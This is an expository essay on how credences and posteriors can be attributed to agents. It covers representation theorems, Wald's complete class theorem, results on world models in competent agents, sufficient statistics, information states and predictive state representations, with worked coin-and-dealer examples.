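Savage's own version allows infinitely many states, but the idea is the same. The theorem assumes nothing about memory. A look-up table that produced suitable preferences would have the same $p$ and $u$ as an agent that calculated those preferences.

*Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, by Richard Bradley, points out that decision theorists often fail to distinguish justifying claims about rational belief from measuring people's actual beliefs. The theorem's assumptions are very demanding for measuring beliefs. People's preferences often violate them, and the theorem then assigns those people no credences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems fail both as an account of what credences are and as an argument that credences ought to be probabilities.

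### One set of choices, two sets of credences

Even when an agent satisfies every assumption, its choices fix its credences only if we already know something about its values. Suppose two farmers are offered contracts that pay $x_1$ pounds if there is a drought and $x_2$ pounds if there isn't. The first farmer thinks drought has a probability of 1/2, but values money twice as much in a drought. The second thinks drought has a probability of 2/3 and values money equally either way. Their expected utilities are

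$$\tfrac12(2x_1)+\tfrac12x_2=x_1+\tfrac12x_2,\qquad \tfrac23x_1+\tfrac13x_2=\tfrac23\left(x_1+\tfrac12x_2\right).$$

One farmer's expected utility from a contract is always two-thirds of the other's, so they rank all contracts in the same order. For example, both would pay up to £66.67 for a contract that pays £100 in a drought. Savage's theorem assigns both a credence of 2/3 in drought, because it uses a utility function that values money equally in every state. Its assumptions require that each farmer prefer more money to less in both states, but not that a pound be worth the same in both.

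Watching the farmers learn doesn't help an observer tell them apart. Suppose they hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a drought as before a normal year. The first farmer's credence in drought rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the second's from 0.67 to 0.86, but the first still values money twice as much in a drought, so they continue to make the same choices. An observer could even attribute to them a credence of 1% in drought before the forecast, if money is worth 198 times as much to them in a drought. Other behaviour, such as what the farmers would pay to make a drought less likely, might separate these interpretations, but Savage's theory doesn't include that example because its acts never change the probabilities of the states.

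Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) keeps the agent's utilities but changes its decision rule. It replaces each probability $p$ with a degree of belief $b=9p+1$, on a scale from 1 to 10. The agent then believes to degree 5.5 that a fair coin will land heads, and to the same degree that it will land tails, but only to degree 10 that it will land one way or the other. These degrees of belief don't add up as probabilities must, since 5.5 and 5.5 make 11, not 10. Yet if the agent chooses the act with the highest total of $u\times(b-1)$, where $u$ is the utility of each outcome, it makes the same choices as an agent that maximises expected utility, because $b-1=9p$. Zynda concludes that an agent we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them.

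One reply is that the two descriptions are the same theory in different notation. Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* proposes an account of when two representations are ways of saying the same thing. The reply seems right for Zynda's scale, since we can convert every $b$ into a $p$ and back without changing anything else. It doesn't work for the farmers, because a 50% chance of drought and a 67% chance are different opinions about the weather, and at most one of them can match how often droughts occur.

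### Interpretation and the Zen monk

David Lewis's account of credence allows for this gap between choices and opinions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an agent's credences are given by the pair of probability and utility functions that best rationalises its behavioural dispositions. The best pair must do more than fit the behaviour, since many pairs fit equally well. An interpreter might reasonably reject the reading on which money is worth 198 times as much in a drought, because nothing else about farmers suggests such odd values. But that judgement draws on what people generally want and know, so the choices alone don't determine which pair is best.

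Donald Davidson's interpretivism also ties belief to rationality. He held that we have no reason to think a creature has beliefs unless we can interpret its words and behaviour as revealing largely consistent ones. *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* develops a related view about credences, on which only their rational causal powers are essential. On this view, an alien like Star Trek's Spock could have credences without ever making our usual errors, but a being that could draw almost none of the inferences it ought to draw would have no credences.

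This version allows credences to take many physical forms, so the counting agent and the curve agent could both have them. It is more doubtful that the look-up table does. The table gives the right forecasts, but no entry affects another, so it's hard to find a state in it that could lead to new beliefs. Anyone who excludes the table for this reason no longer holds that behaviour alone is enough.

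Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that several leading accounts of this kind fail. Their best-known example is a Zen monk who has beliefs about the world but no preferences. The monk might think rain more likely than not, but no bet or choice could reveal this credence because the monk is indifferent between all acts. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than try to define it through preferences.

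One reply is that such a monk is harder to imagine than it seems, since even someone indifferent to worldly goods would probably prefer truth to falsehood. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) defends the preference-based approach, which critics often dismiss as behaviourist, and quotes Ramsey, who called the degree of a belief one of its causal properties. Ramsey's remark suggests another reply. A causal property can exist without ever having an effect, so the monk's credence in rain might consist in what it would lead the monk to do if the monk wanted to stay dry. That seems plausible for a person, but it requires a fact about the monk that no actual behaviour reveals. The same difficulty arises for a device that prints forecasts but has no desires.

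### Wald's complete class theorem

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible act. The statistician Abraham Wald proved a result in the 1940s that requires much less. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation, and its risk in a given state of the world is its average loss there. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A Bayes rule minimises average risk under some prior. Wald's complete class theorem says that, under suitable conditions, every rule that no other rule dominates is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules.

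In the simplest case there are finitely many states, the agent may choose at random between rules, and the set of achievable risks is bounded and includes its own boundary. No limits are then needed. Suppose a coin's bias is either 3/4 or 1/4, and an agent must say which after seeing one toss. There are four rules that don't use chance:

| Rule | Chance of error if the bias is 3/4 | Chance of error if the bias is 1/4 |
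|---|---|---|
| Always say 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Always say 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Say 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Say 1/4 after heads and 3/4 after tails | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The third rule dominates the fourth. A plot shows why every undominated rule has a prior. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its two chances of error, and choosing at random between rules fills in the region between the points. An undominated rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region, so a straight line can pass through it with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the prior. Between "always say 3/4" and the third rule, for example, the edge falls three units for every unit it moves right, which corresponds to prior odds of three to one in favour of a bias of 3/4.

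This makes it easy to count as Bayesian. "Always say 3/4" is a Bayes rule for anyone whose prior probability for that bias is at least 3/4, so a card with "3/4" printed on it counts as making optimal use of the evidence. The rule that follows the toss is a Bayes rule for every prior between 1/4 and 3/4, so an agent's behaviour under that rule doesn't reveal which of these priors it has. The problem of the two farmers arises here too, because doubling the loss in one state has the same effect as doubling the prior odds on that state. Wald's theorem guarantees that some prior fits, but that prior may be absurd, and nothing in the agent has to correspond to it.

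Limits of Bayes rules matter when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent measures a quantity with normally distributed error of variance 1, and its loss is the squared error of its estimate. With a normal prior centred on zero, the best estimate is 0.9 times the measurement if the prior's variance is 9, and 0.99 times if it is 99. Reporting the measurement itself is the limit of these rules as the prior gets flatter, but it isn't the Bayes rule for any ordinary prior. Not every limit is a good rule, since Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when an agent estimates three or more such quantities together, another rule dominates reporting the raw measurements.

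### World models in competent agents

An undominated rule can come from a very inaccurate prior. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something stronger by assuming that an agent succeeds at many tasks. Their agent moves through a finite set of states. It can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The paper calls the full set of these transition probabilities a world model.

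The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. An agent is competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal of that depth or less

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{agent})\ge(1-\delta)\,\max P(\text{success}),$$

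where the maximum is over all possible ways of acting. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

To extract the world model, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and sees which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.3. The robot must aim for the door to open either at most $r$ times in ten pushes or more than $r$ times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. When $r=2$, "more than two" has a 62% chance of success. When $r=3$, "at most three" has a 65% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" at $r=3$, and the observer estimates the probability at about 3/10. A robot with $\delta=0.4$ might switch at $r=2$, so the estimate would be less precise.

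These queries work much like de Finetti's bets, but the agent's only prize is success, which the definition of competence counts equally in every state. That avoids the problem of the two farmers, provided the agent really is pursuing the goals it receives. Let $p$ be the true value of $P_{ss'}(a)$ for some transition, and $\hat p$ the observer's estimate of it. Richens and colleagues prove that

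$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it is competent at sufficiently long tasks. Rare events are an exception. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the transition is possible.

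The result depends on long tasks. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It will push the door rather than pull it whether the chances of success are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer useful limits on any transition probability from such an agent's choices.

They also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agents learnt to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

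Unlike Savage's, the recovered model is a model of the actual world. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random, but this wouldn't show that it has learnt anything. They can also recover an agent's subjective model by redefining competence as doing well according to the agent's own model rather than in reality, but this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

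### What the theorems say about uncertainty

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. The observer now looks at which first action is more likely, and $\delta$ must be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin between two alternatives always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, so at $\delta=1/2$ its choices might carry no information. With 100 trials of a transition with probability 0.5, the error bound is about 0.08 for $\delta=0.1$ and 0.12 for $\delta=0.4$.

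Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals can be enough. The observer might ask the robot to choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. A perfect robot would choose three failures over one opening, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$ is more than 0.3, but one opening over four failures, since $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$ is less. These two choices place the probability of an opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

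Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem still holds, even if every state looks the same, because the agent needs its knowledge only for the first action, when it chooses between the two alternatives. After that it can act at random. In a finite world where every state is reachable from every other, it will eventually visit the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent may achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its observations might not need to know the transition probabilities.

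The theorems recover how the world changes, which is one ingredient of filtering, but not the belief state that filtering produces. In the original setting, the agent sees the present state, so it has no uncertainty about it. In Cifuentes's setting, the agent may be extremely uncertain about the present state, but it can succeed without keeping track of where it probably is. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model or what it knows in any deeper sense.

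In the dealer's two-coin game, the equivalent of the recovered model would include the one-in-ten chance of a swap but not the agent's credence that the bent coin is now on the table. After one head and one tail, that credence was 0.41 or 0.46, depending on their order. To recover it from behaviour, an observer would need tasks in which the best action depends on how likely the bent coin is to be in use. An even-money bet on the bent coin wouldn't be enough, because an agent with either credence would refuse it.

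## How much of the posterior a compact memory must keep

How much of a posterior a memory must keep depends on what the agent will use it for. An agent that only has to accept or refuse an even-money bet on the dealer's bent coin can safely treat credences of 0.41 and 0.46 as the same, but one that has to name a price for the bet must distinguish them. The four views disagree about an agent that keeps only part of the posterior.

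### The even-odds bettor

Consider again the agent that starts with a flat prior over a coin's bias and stores only the lead of heads over tails. Before every toss it must now stake £1 at even odds on one side or the other. After $k$ heads and $m$ tails, its forecast of heads should be

$$\frac{k+1}{k+m+2},$$

which is above one half exactly when $k$ is greater than $m$. The best bet is therefore always on the side that has come up more often, and if the two are level, either will do. So the difference $d=k-m$ is all the agent needs to bet perfectly for ever.

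Two heads and no tails leave the agent at $d=2$, and so do 51 heads and 49 tails. After the two heads, the posterior is Beta(3,1), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.19. After the hundred tosses, it is Beta(52,50), with a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.05. So $d$ doesn't determine the posterior, and the agent can't even work out its bet's expected profit, which is 50p in the first case and 2p in the second.

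The memory lacks only the number of tosses. If there have been 100 tosses and heads lead by two, there were 51 heads. So if the agent can see a counter of rounds, its memory and the counter together still determine the posterior. The counter no longer helps if the dealer sometimes tosses the coin out of the agent's sight.

The bet on the next toss depends only on the sign of $d$, but an agent that stored only the sign could not update it correctly. Heads are ahead after one head and after two, but a tail would level the count in the first case and leave heads ahead in the second. No memory that supports perfect betting can store less than $d$. Two different values of $d$ after the same number of tosses are at least two apart, so some run of further tosses would give them opposite signs. For example, if one history has left $d$ at 3 and another at 5, four more tails take them to −1 and 1,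 which require opposite bets. The agent's memory must therefore have differed between the two histories before those four tails.

The agent cannot decide from $d=k-m$ alone if a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 60p instead of 50p. It should buy the ticket if its forecast is above 0.6, which is equivalent to $2k-3m>1$. It should therefore buy after two heads, when $2k-3m$ is 4, and refuse after 51 heads and 49 tails, when it is −45, although $d$ is 2 in both cases. If the price is always 60p, the agent can store only $2k-3m$, adding 2 for each head and subtracting 3 for each tail. But if tickets sometimes cost 50p and sometimes 60p, it needs both $d$ and $e=2k-3m$. Storing these two numbers is equivalent to storing both counts, since $k=3d-e$ and $m=2d-e$.

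Letting the agent choose how much to bet has a similar effect. To make its money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the agent should bet half of it after the two heads, but only 2% after the hundred tosses.

So the even-odds bettor is as-if Bayesian for one narrow task. Its memory doesn't represent its posterior, either explicitly or implicitly. The memory does have consistent readings, as the heads-minus-tails machine showed, but they involve pairs of biases such as 0.7 and 0.3, and none matches the flat prior.

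### Sufficient for what?

Statisticians distinguish a memory that is sufficient for a parameter, such as the coin's bias, from one that is sufficient for prediction. The notebook *Sufficient Statistics* describes a predictively sufficient statistic as one from which we can predict future observations as well as if we had the whole past. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the condition for a single step:

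$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=P(x_{t+1}\mid S_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the summary of the first $t$ observations.

An agent needs to remember much less to predict the next observation than to predict the whole future. With a flat prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.67 both after 3 heads and 1 tail and after 7 heads and 3 tails. An agent that remembered only this number could predict the next toss but couldn't correctly update its forecast afterward, because the same result would change the forecast by a different amount in each case. A memory is sufficient for the whole future if the agent can use it to predict the next observation and can update it using only its old value and the new observation.

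Chedid uses a result from information theory to measure what an insufficient memory costs. The measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. Let $p^*$ be the ideal forecast from the full history, $p^S$ the best forecast from the summary and $\hat p$ the agent's actual forecast. The average excess loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|\hat p)=\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|p^S)+\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^S\|\hat p)$$

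Part of a forecaster's excess loss comes from information missing from the memory, and the rest comes from poor use of the information that is there. In Chedid's example, two equally likely histories warrant forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 but leave the same summary. The best forecast from that summary is 0.5, and its average log loss is 0.368 higher than that of forecasts made from the full histories. A forecaster that announces 0.6 instead adds another 0.020. Better training could remove the 0.020, but the 0.368 would remain however good the forecaster became, because the summary doesn't distinguish the two histories.

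The even-odds bettor can do poorly by this measure and still bet perfectly. If its two histories with $d=2$ were equally likely, the best forecast from $d$ would be 0.63, with an average loss of about 0.03.

A third standard is whether the memory lets the agent choose well. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) restates the classic result that an exact belief state is enough to predict observations and choose actions, provided the agent knows how the world works and how rewards are determined. Kim adds that a memory sufficient for prediction may not be sufficient for choice. Suppose someone watches a ring go into one of two boxes, which then stay shut. If nothing they see later depends on which box holds the ring, a memory built only to predict what they see can drop that fact, even though they would need it if someone offered them the ring for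 naming the right box.

This gap closes if the reward counts as an observation, because the agent must then predict whether it will get the ring. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* notes that reinforcement learning researchers usually make this assumption without stating it.

### When a summary can stay small

The coin is a lucky case, since two counts summarise any number of tosses. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem identifies the models for which something similar is possible. They are the exponential families, whose probabilities have the form

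$$p(x\mid\theta)=h(x)\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{r}\eta_j(\theta)\,T_j(x)-A(\theta)\Big).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of many observations adds their values of $T_j$, so $r$ running totals and the number of observations are sufficient. For a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, the totals are the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) says that statisticians discovered these families through this property.

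The theorem states the converse. Suppose an agent makes independent measurements from the same distribution, and the range of possible values doesn't depend on $\theta$. If the densities and the statistic are smooth enough, a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as data accumulate exists only for an exponential family. In other models, the dimension of any sufficient statistic increases with the sample size (*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, 2015).

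The theorem can fail without its conditions. If waits for a bus are evenly spread between zero and an unknown maximum, the longest wait so far and the number of waits are sufficient, even though these distributions do not form an exponential family. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires that the range of possible waits not depend on the unknown maximum. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Jeffreys's statement of the theorem omitted this requirement, and that the evenly spread distribution is a counterexample to his version. The theorem also requires smoothness, because otherwise an agent could pack any number of measurements into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 became 0.1324.

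A lighthouse shows how badly compression can fail. It stands one kilometre offshore, opposite an unknown point $\theta$ on a straight coast, and flashes in random directions. The flashes that reach the coast do so at points $x$ with density

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{\pi\,(1+(x-\theta)^2)}.$$

After $n$ flashes, the posterior is the prior divided by the product of the terms $1+(x_i-\theta)^2$, up to a constant. The product is a polynomial in $\theta$ whose zeros are the complex numbers $x_i\pm\sqrt{-1}$. The exact posterior and the prior together therefore determine where every flash landed, though not in what order. So the exact posterior is as large as the data, whether the agent stores it as a curve or in a code.

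If the lighthouse could stand opposite only two points, the agent would need to keep only the log-odds between them. With $K$ possible points, it would need $K-1$ log-odds. Any finite set of distributions with the same range of outcomes is an exponential family, and its totals are sums of log-likelihood ratios.

This also helps explain why an agent can track a hidden state with a belief vector of fixed length. In the dealer's game, the observations are not independent draws from one distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent only wants to know which of finitely many states the world is in now, and the filtering recursion computes the new probabilities from the old ones and the latest observation. If the world has 1,000 hidden states, the agent needs to store 999 numbers, however long it watches.

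This holds only if the agent knows the rules by which the world changes. If it doesn't know how often the dealer swaps coins, it also needs a curve over possible swap rates. After $n$ tosses, the likelihood is a polynomial of degree $n-1$ in the swap rate, so the formula for the curve gets longer with every toss.

A fixed quantity of numbers can also take a growing amount of storage. The counts for 1,000 tosses fit into 20 binary digits. The dealer's game needs only one probability, but it can take a new value after almost every sequence of tosses, so storing it exactly takes more and more digits, and any real memory has to round it.

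### Memories for choosing well

Åström showed in 1965 that a belief state is enough for choosing actions. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) made this result the basis for practical algorithms by describing the shape of the solution. The expected reward of any fixed plan is an average of its rewards in the different hidden states, weighted by the belief, so its graph against the belief is a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two states. At each belief, the best plan is the one whose line or surface is highest. Over a finite number of steps, the graph of the best plan's value is therefore convex and made of flat pieces.

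Suppose an agent can bet £1 at even odds on whether the dealer is using the bent coin or the fair one. If $b$ is the probability that the bent coin is in use, the expected profit is $2b-1$ from betting on the bent coin and $1-2b$ from betting on the fair coin. Plotted against $b$, the larger of these two values forms a V with its lowest point at $b=0.5$. Credences of 0.41 and 0.46 are on the same arm of the V, so the best bet is the same for both. To act now, the agent needs to know only which arm it is on, but this is usually not enough to work out which arm it will be on next.

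Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, set out what a memory needs if an agent is to plan with it. They call a memory an information state if it meets two conditions. It must determine the expected reward of each action, and it must determine the probabilities of its own next value, so that in both cases the full history would add nothing. In symbols, with $h_t$ the history, $z_t$ the memory and $a_t$ the action,

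$$\mathbb E[R_t\mid h_t,a_t]=\mathbb E[R_t\mid z_t,a_t],\qquad P(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

An agent whose memory is an information state can always find an optimal plan. The belief state and the complete history are both information states.

Neither condition requires the memory to predict what the agent will see. A robot cleaning a room with a television on can ignore the picture if the picture has no effect on the dirt. Its memory will be sufficient for cleaning, even though it will poorly predict what the camera will show next.

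Subramanian and colleagues also describe a machine whose wear can be seen only by paying for an inspection. Its condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. If the machine was in good order three weeks ago and has a 10% chance of failing each week, the probability that it still works is 0.73. If the weekly chance is 20%, the probability is 0.51. The memory is the same in both cases, and the rest of the agent supplies the failure rate, just as different priors turn the same counts into different forecasts. An agent that didn't know the failure rate could still learn by trial and error when to inspect, without computing a posterior.

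The bettor's difference $d$ is not an information state under the definition in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, which requires one formula for expected reward at all times. When $d=2$, the expected profit is 50p after two tosses but 2p after a hundred. The difference does qualify under Subramanian and colleagues' definition for a fixed number of rounds, which allows the formula to depend on the round. Again, $d$ lacks only the counter, and the bets are optimal without it, so being an information state guarantees good choices but isn't necessary for them.

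Real memories rarely meet such conditions exactly. Suppose a memory predicts the expected reward with error $\varepsilon$ and the probabilities of its own next value with error $\delta$. If a reward one step later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ as much, then planning with this memory costs the agent at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\big[\varepsilon+\gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\big]$$

compared with the best use of the full history. Here $V$ is the total future reward that the agent calculates from its memory. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, $\rho(V)$ is half the gap between the largest and smallest values of $V$.

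If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent can collect at most 10, so $\rho(V)$ is at most 5. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 2 when $\delta=0.02$ and at most 0.38 when $\delta=0.002$. A useful bound therefore requires accurate predictions, because small errors build up over a long future. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) derives a tighter version.

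This bound is relevant to the four views because it contains no posterior. A designer can estimate both errors from data and train a memory to reduce them. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* reports that adding this objective to standard training methods significantly improved performance in the larger, more complicated environments of a grid-world benchmark.

### State without hidden states

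Predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2001, do not use hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that someone who knew the probabilities of all possible tests would know everything about the system's state. An agent can usually store far fewer, because the probabilities of a few core tests determine the rest.

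We can find how many core tests a system needs by imagining a table with a row for each history and a column for each test, where each entry is the probability of that test after that history. If every column is a weighted sum of the same $k$ columns, those $k$ tests can serve as the core. The smallest such $k$ is the table's rank. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that $k$ core tests are enough for a linear representation of this kind exactly when the rank is at most $k$.

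In the dealer's game the rank is two, and since the probabilities of heads and tails add up to one, a single forecast $f$ of heads on the next toss is enough. It starts at 0.625, and the agent updates it by a simple rule:

$$\text{after heads: } f\leftarrow 1.125-\frac{0.3}{f},\qquad \text{after tails: } f\leftarrow 0.325+\frac{0.1}{1-f}$$

A head takes $f$ to 0.645, and a tail then takes it to 0.607. If the tail comes first, $f$ ends at 0.618. These are exactly the forecasts of an agent that filters by Bayes' rule, but the rule for updating $f$ doesn't refer to a dealer, coins or swaps. An observer who knows about the coins can convert $f$ into a belief, since the probability that the bent coin is in use on the next toss is $4f-2$.

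*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) says the predictive state is, in general, the belief vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. When there are more hidden states than core tests, different beliefs can give the same predictive state, in which case the belief can't be recovered from the predictions.

Computational mechanics, a theory from physics about the structure of random processes, reaches a similar idea by grouping histories. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) states its principle that two pasts are equivalent if and only if they lead to the same prediction about the future. Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state. *Computational Mechanics*, by Shalizi and James Crutchfield, proves that causal states are sufficient for prediction, minimal and unique. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping that predicts equally well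 must subdivide the causal states, apart from cases with probability zero.

A light that alternates between red and green has two causal states once an observer has seen it. Before the first look, the observer is in a third state, in which red and green are equally likely. This state works like a belief about which of the other two the light is in, and the observer never returns to it after looking. The dealer's game has infinitely many causal states, one for each value that $f$ can reach, although the dealer has only two coins. A minimal memory for prediction can therefore be much larger than the hidden mechanism that produces the observations.

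### Getting a posterior from forecasts

An agent that stores only forecasts seems to have no posterior. For some kinds of data, however, the forecasts determine one. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations, as with tosses of a single coin of unknown bias. De Finetti's representation theorem says that if an agent's probabilities for an infinite sequence are exchangeable, they are the same as if someone had drawn a distribution $F$ from a prior $\pi$ and then drawn every observation independently from $F$. For the coin, this means that

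$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{m}\,d\pi(\theta),$$

and only one prior $\pi$ fits.

The counting agent shows how an observer can find the prior. Before any tosses, it gives $n$ heads in a row a probability of

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\cdots\times\tfrac{n}{n+1}=\tfrac{1}{n+1}.$$

Under any prior, the probability of $n$ heads in a row is the average of $\theta^n$. The averages for all $n$ determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and only the flat distribution gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $n$. An agent's posterior can therefore be recovered from its prices for tickets on longer and longer runs of heads.

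The theorem applies only to sequences that could continue forever. If someone draws both balls from a bag with one red and one black ball, the draws are exchangeable, since red then black is as likely as black then red. But two reds are impossible. If the draws were independent with an unknown chance of red, that chance would have to be zero to rule out two reds. No prior can satisfy this, because the first ball is red half the time.

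*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews an approach to statistics that starts with forecasts. De Finetti held that probabilities properly concern events we can observe, and treated parameters as a tool for getting from past events to future ones. On this approach, a statistician writes down a rule for forecasting the next observation and works out what it implies. The rule gives an exchangeable sequence if its forecasts don't depend on the order of past observations and, after any history, the next two observations are equally probable in either order. If the rule for a coin is also linear in the observed proportion of heads, the implied prior must be a Beta distribution. So the averager with a shrinking step size has a flat prior even if its engineer never chose one.

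In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about observations we haven't made. If we saw infinitely many tosses of a coin, we would know its bias. In their procedure, called predictive resampling, the agent simulates the next observation from its own forecast, updates the forecast as if the observation were real, and repeats this many times. It then calculates the quantity of interest from the completed data. Further runs give different answers, and the distribution of those answers is the posterior.

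The counting agent can do this with an urn. After three heads and one tail, it puts four white balls and two black ones in the urn. It draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of white balls settles at a different value in each run, and over many runs those values follow the Beta(4,2) distribution, which is the posterior. Fong and colleagues show the same thing for a bell curve with an unknown mean. Starting from 10 observations, they simulated 1,000 more in each run, and the distribution of the final estimates of the mean was very close to the exact posterior. Doob's theorem of 1949 guarantees that the match becomes exact as the number of simulated observations goes to infinity.

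How much an agent's forecast changes with each observation also shows how uncertain it is. After two heads, one more head would raise the counting agent's forecast from 0.75 to 0.80, but after 51 heads and 49 tails, it would raise the forecast only from 0.510 to 0.515. Fortini and Petrone prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior after many observations is close to a bell curve centred on the current forecast, and they calculate its width from the sizes of the past changes.

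Fong and colleagues go further by dropping exchangeability. They mainly require that the forecasts form a martingale, meaning the agent never expects its next forecast to be higher or lower than its current one. The resulting martingale posterior needs neither a likelihood nor a prior. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls it "prior-free" in the sense that nobody specifies an explicit prior, and lists later extensions to time series and other kinds of data.

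The martingale condition is weak enough to allow some very strange posteriors. One example comes from an averager with a constant step size, which starts at 1/2 and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each new result. After three heads and then a tail, it forecasts heads with probability 0.57. If the tail comes first, the forecast is 0.60, so its probabilities are not exchangeable. Its forecasts still form a martingale, because rises and falls cancel out on average under those probabilities. From 0.57, for example, the forecast has a 57% chance of rising by 0.043 and a 43% chance of falling by 0.057.

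But when this device simulates its own future, its steps never shrink, and its forecast can settle only at 0 or 1. After three heads and a tail, its martingale posterior therefore gives a 57% chance that the coin lands heads essentially always and a 43% chance that it lands tails essentially always. Nobody would design an agent to believe this, although the device may forecast quite well as a rough way of tracking a changing coin. Fortini and Petrone regard it as an open problem which forecasting rules balance learning and settling down well.

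The predictive school strengthens the case for counting implicit encodings as beliefs. If a memory fixes an agent's forecasts for every possible continuation of an exchangeable sequence, it also fixes exactly one posterior over the long-run frequencies, so an observer who attributes that posterior to the agent isn't inventing it. Someone who thinks the posterior must be stored can still object that the agent might never run the simulation that would produce it.

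### One set of forecasts, two dealers

Hidden states are different, because perfect forecasts of everything observable can leave them undetermined. The simplest reason is that some hypotheses make identical predictions. If the dealer had two bent coins that both landed heads three times in four, no sequence of tosses could show which one was in use. *Sufficient Statistics* describes a 1977 paper in which Giorgio Picci deals with this by grouping all the hypotheses that give the same distribution of observations. Data can change an agent's credence in a group, but not the relative credences within it, which the prior sets.

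Even the overall structure of the hidden world can be undetermined. The original dealer's coins land heads 50% and 75% of the time. Now imagine a second dealer, whose coins land heads 54% and 70% of the time. This dealer begins with the 70% coin with probability 0.53, and the chance of a swap depends on how the last toss landed:

| Coin in use | Chance of a swap after heads | Chance of a swap after tails |
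|---|---|---|
| 54% coin | 18% | 1.5% |
| 70% coin | 2.2% | 26% |

Apart from rounding in these figures, the two dealers produce every sequence of tosses with the same probability. After a first toss of heads, an agent that believes in the first dealer assigns probability 0.58 to the next toss using the bent coin, while one that believes in the second assigns 0.66 to it using the 70% coin. Both forecast heads with probability 0.645, and their forecasts will always agree. An agent that stores only $f$ fits both descriptions equally well.

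The second dealer breaks the earlier assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, because the swaps also depend on the last result. Many treatments of partially observed decision problems make a similar assumption, but *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* uses a more general definition that allows this dealer. Telling the dealers apart would require looking at the coins or interfering with the game, and either would produce new observations that $f$ was never meant to predict.

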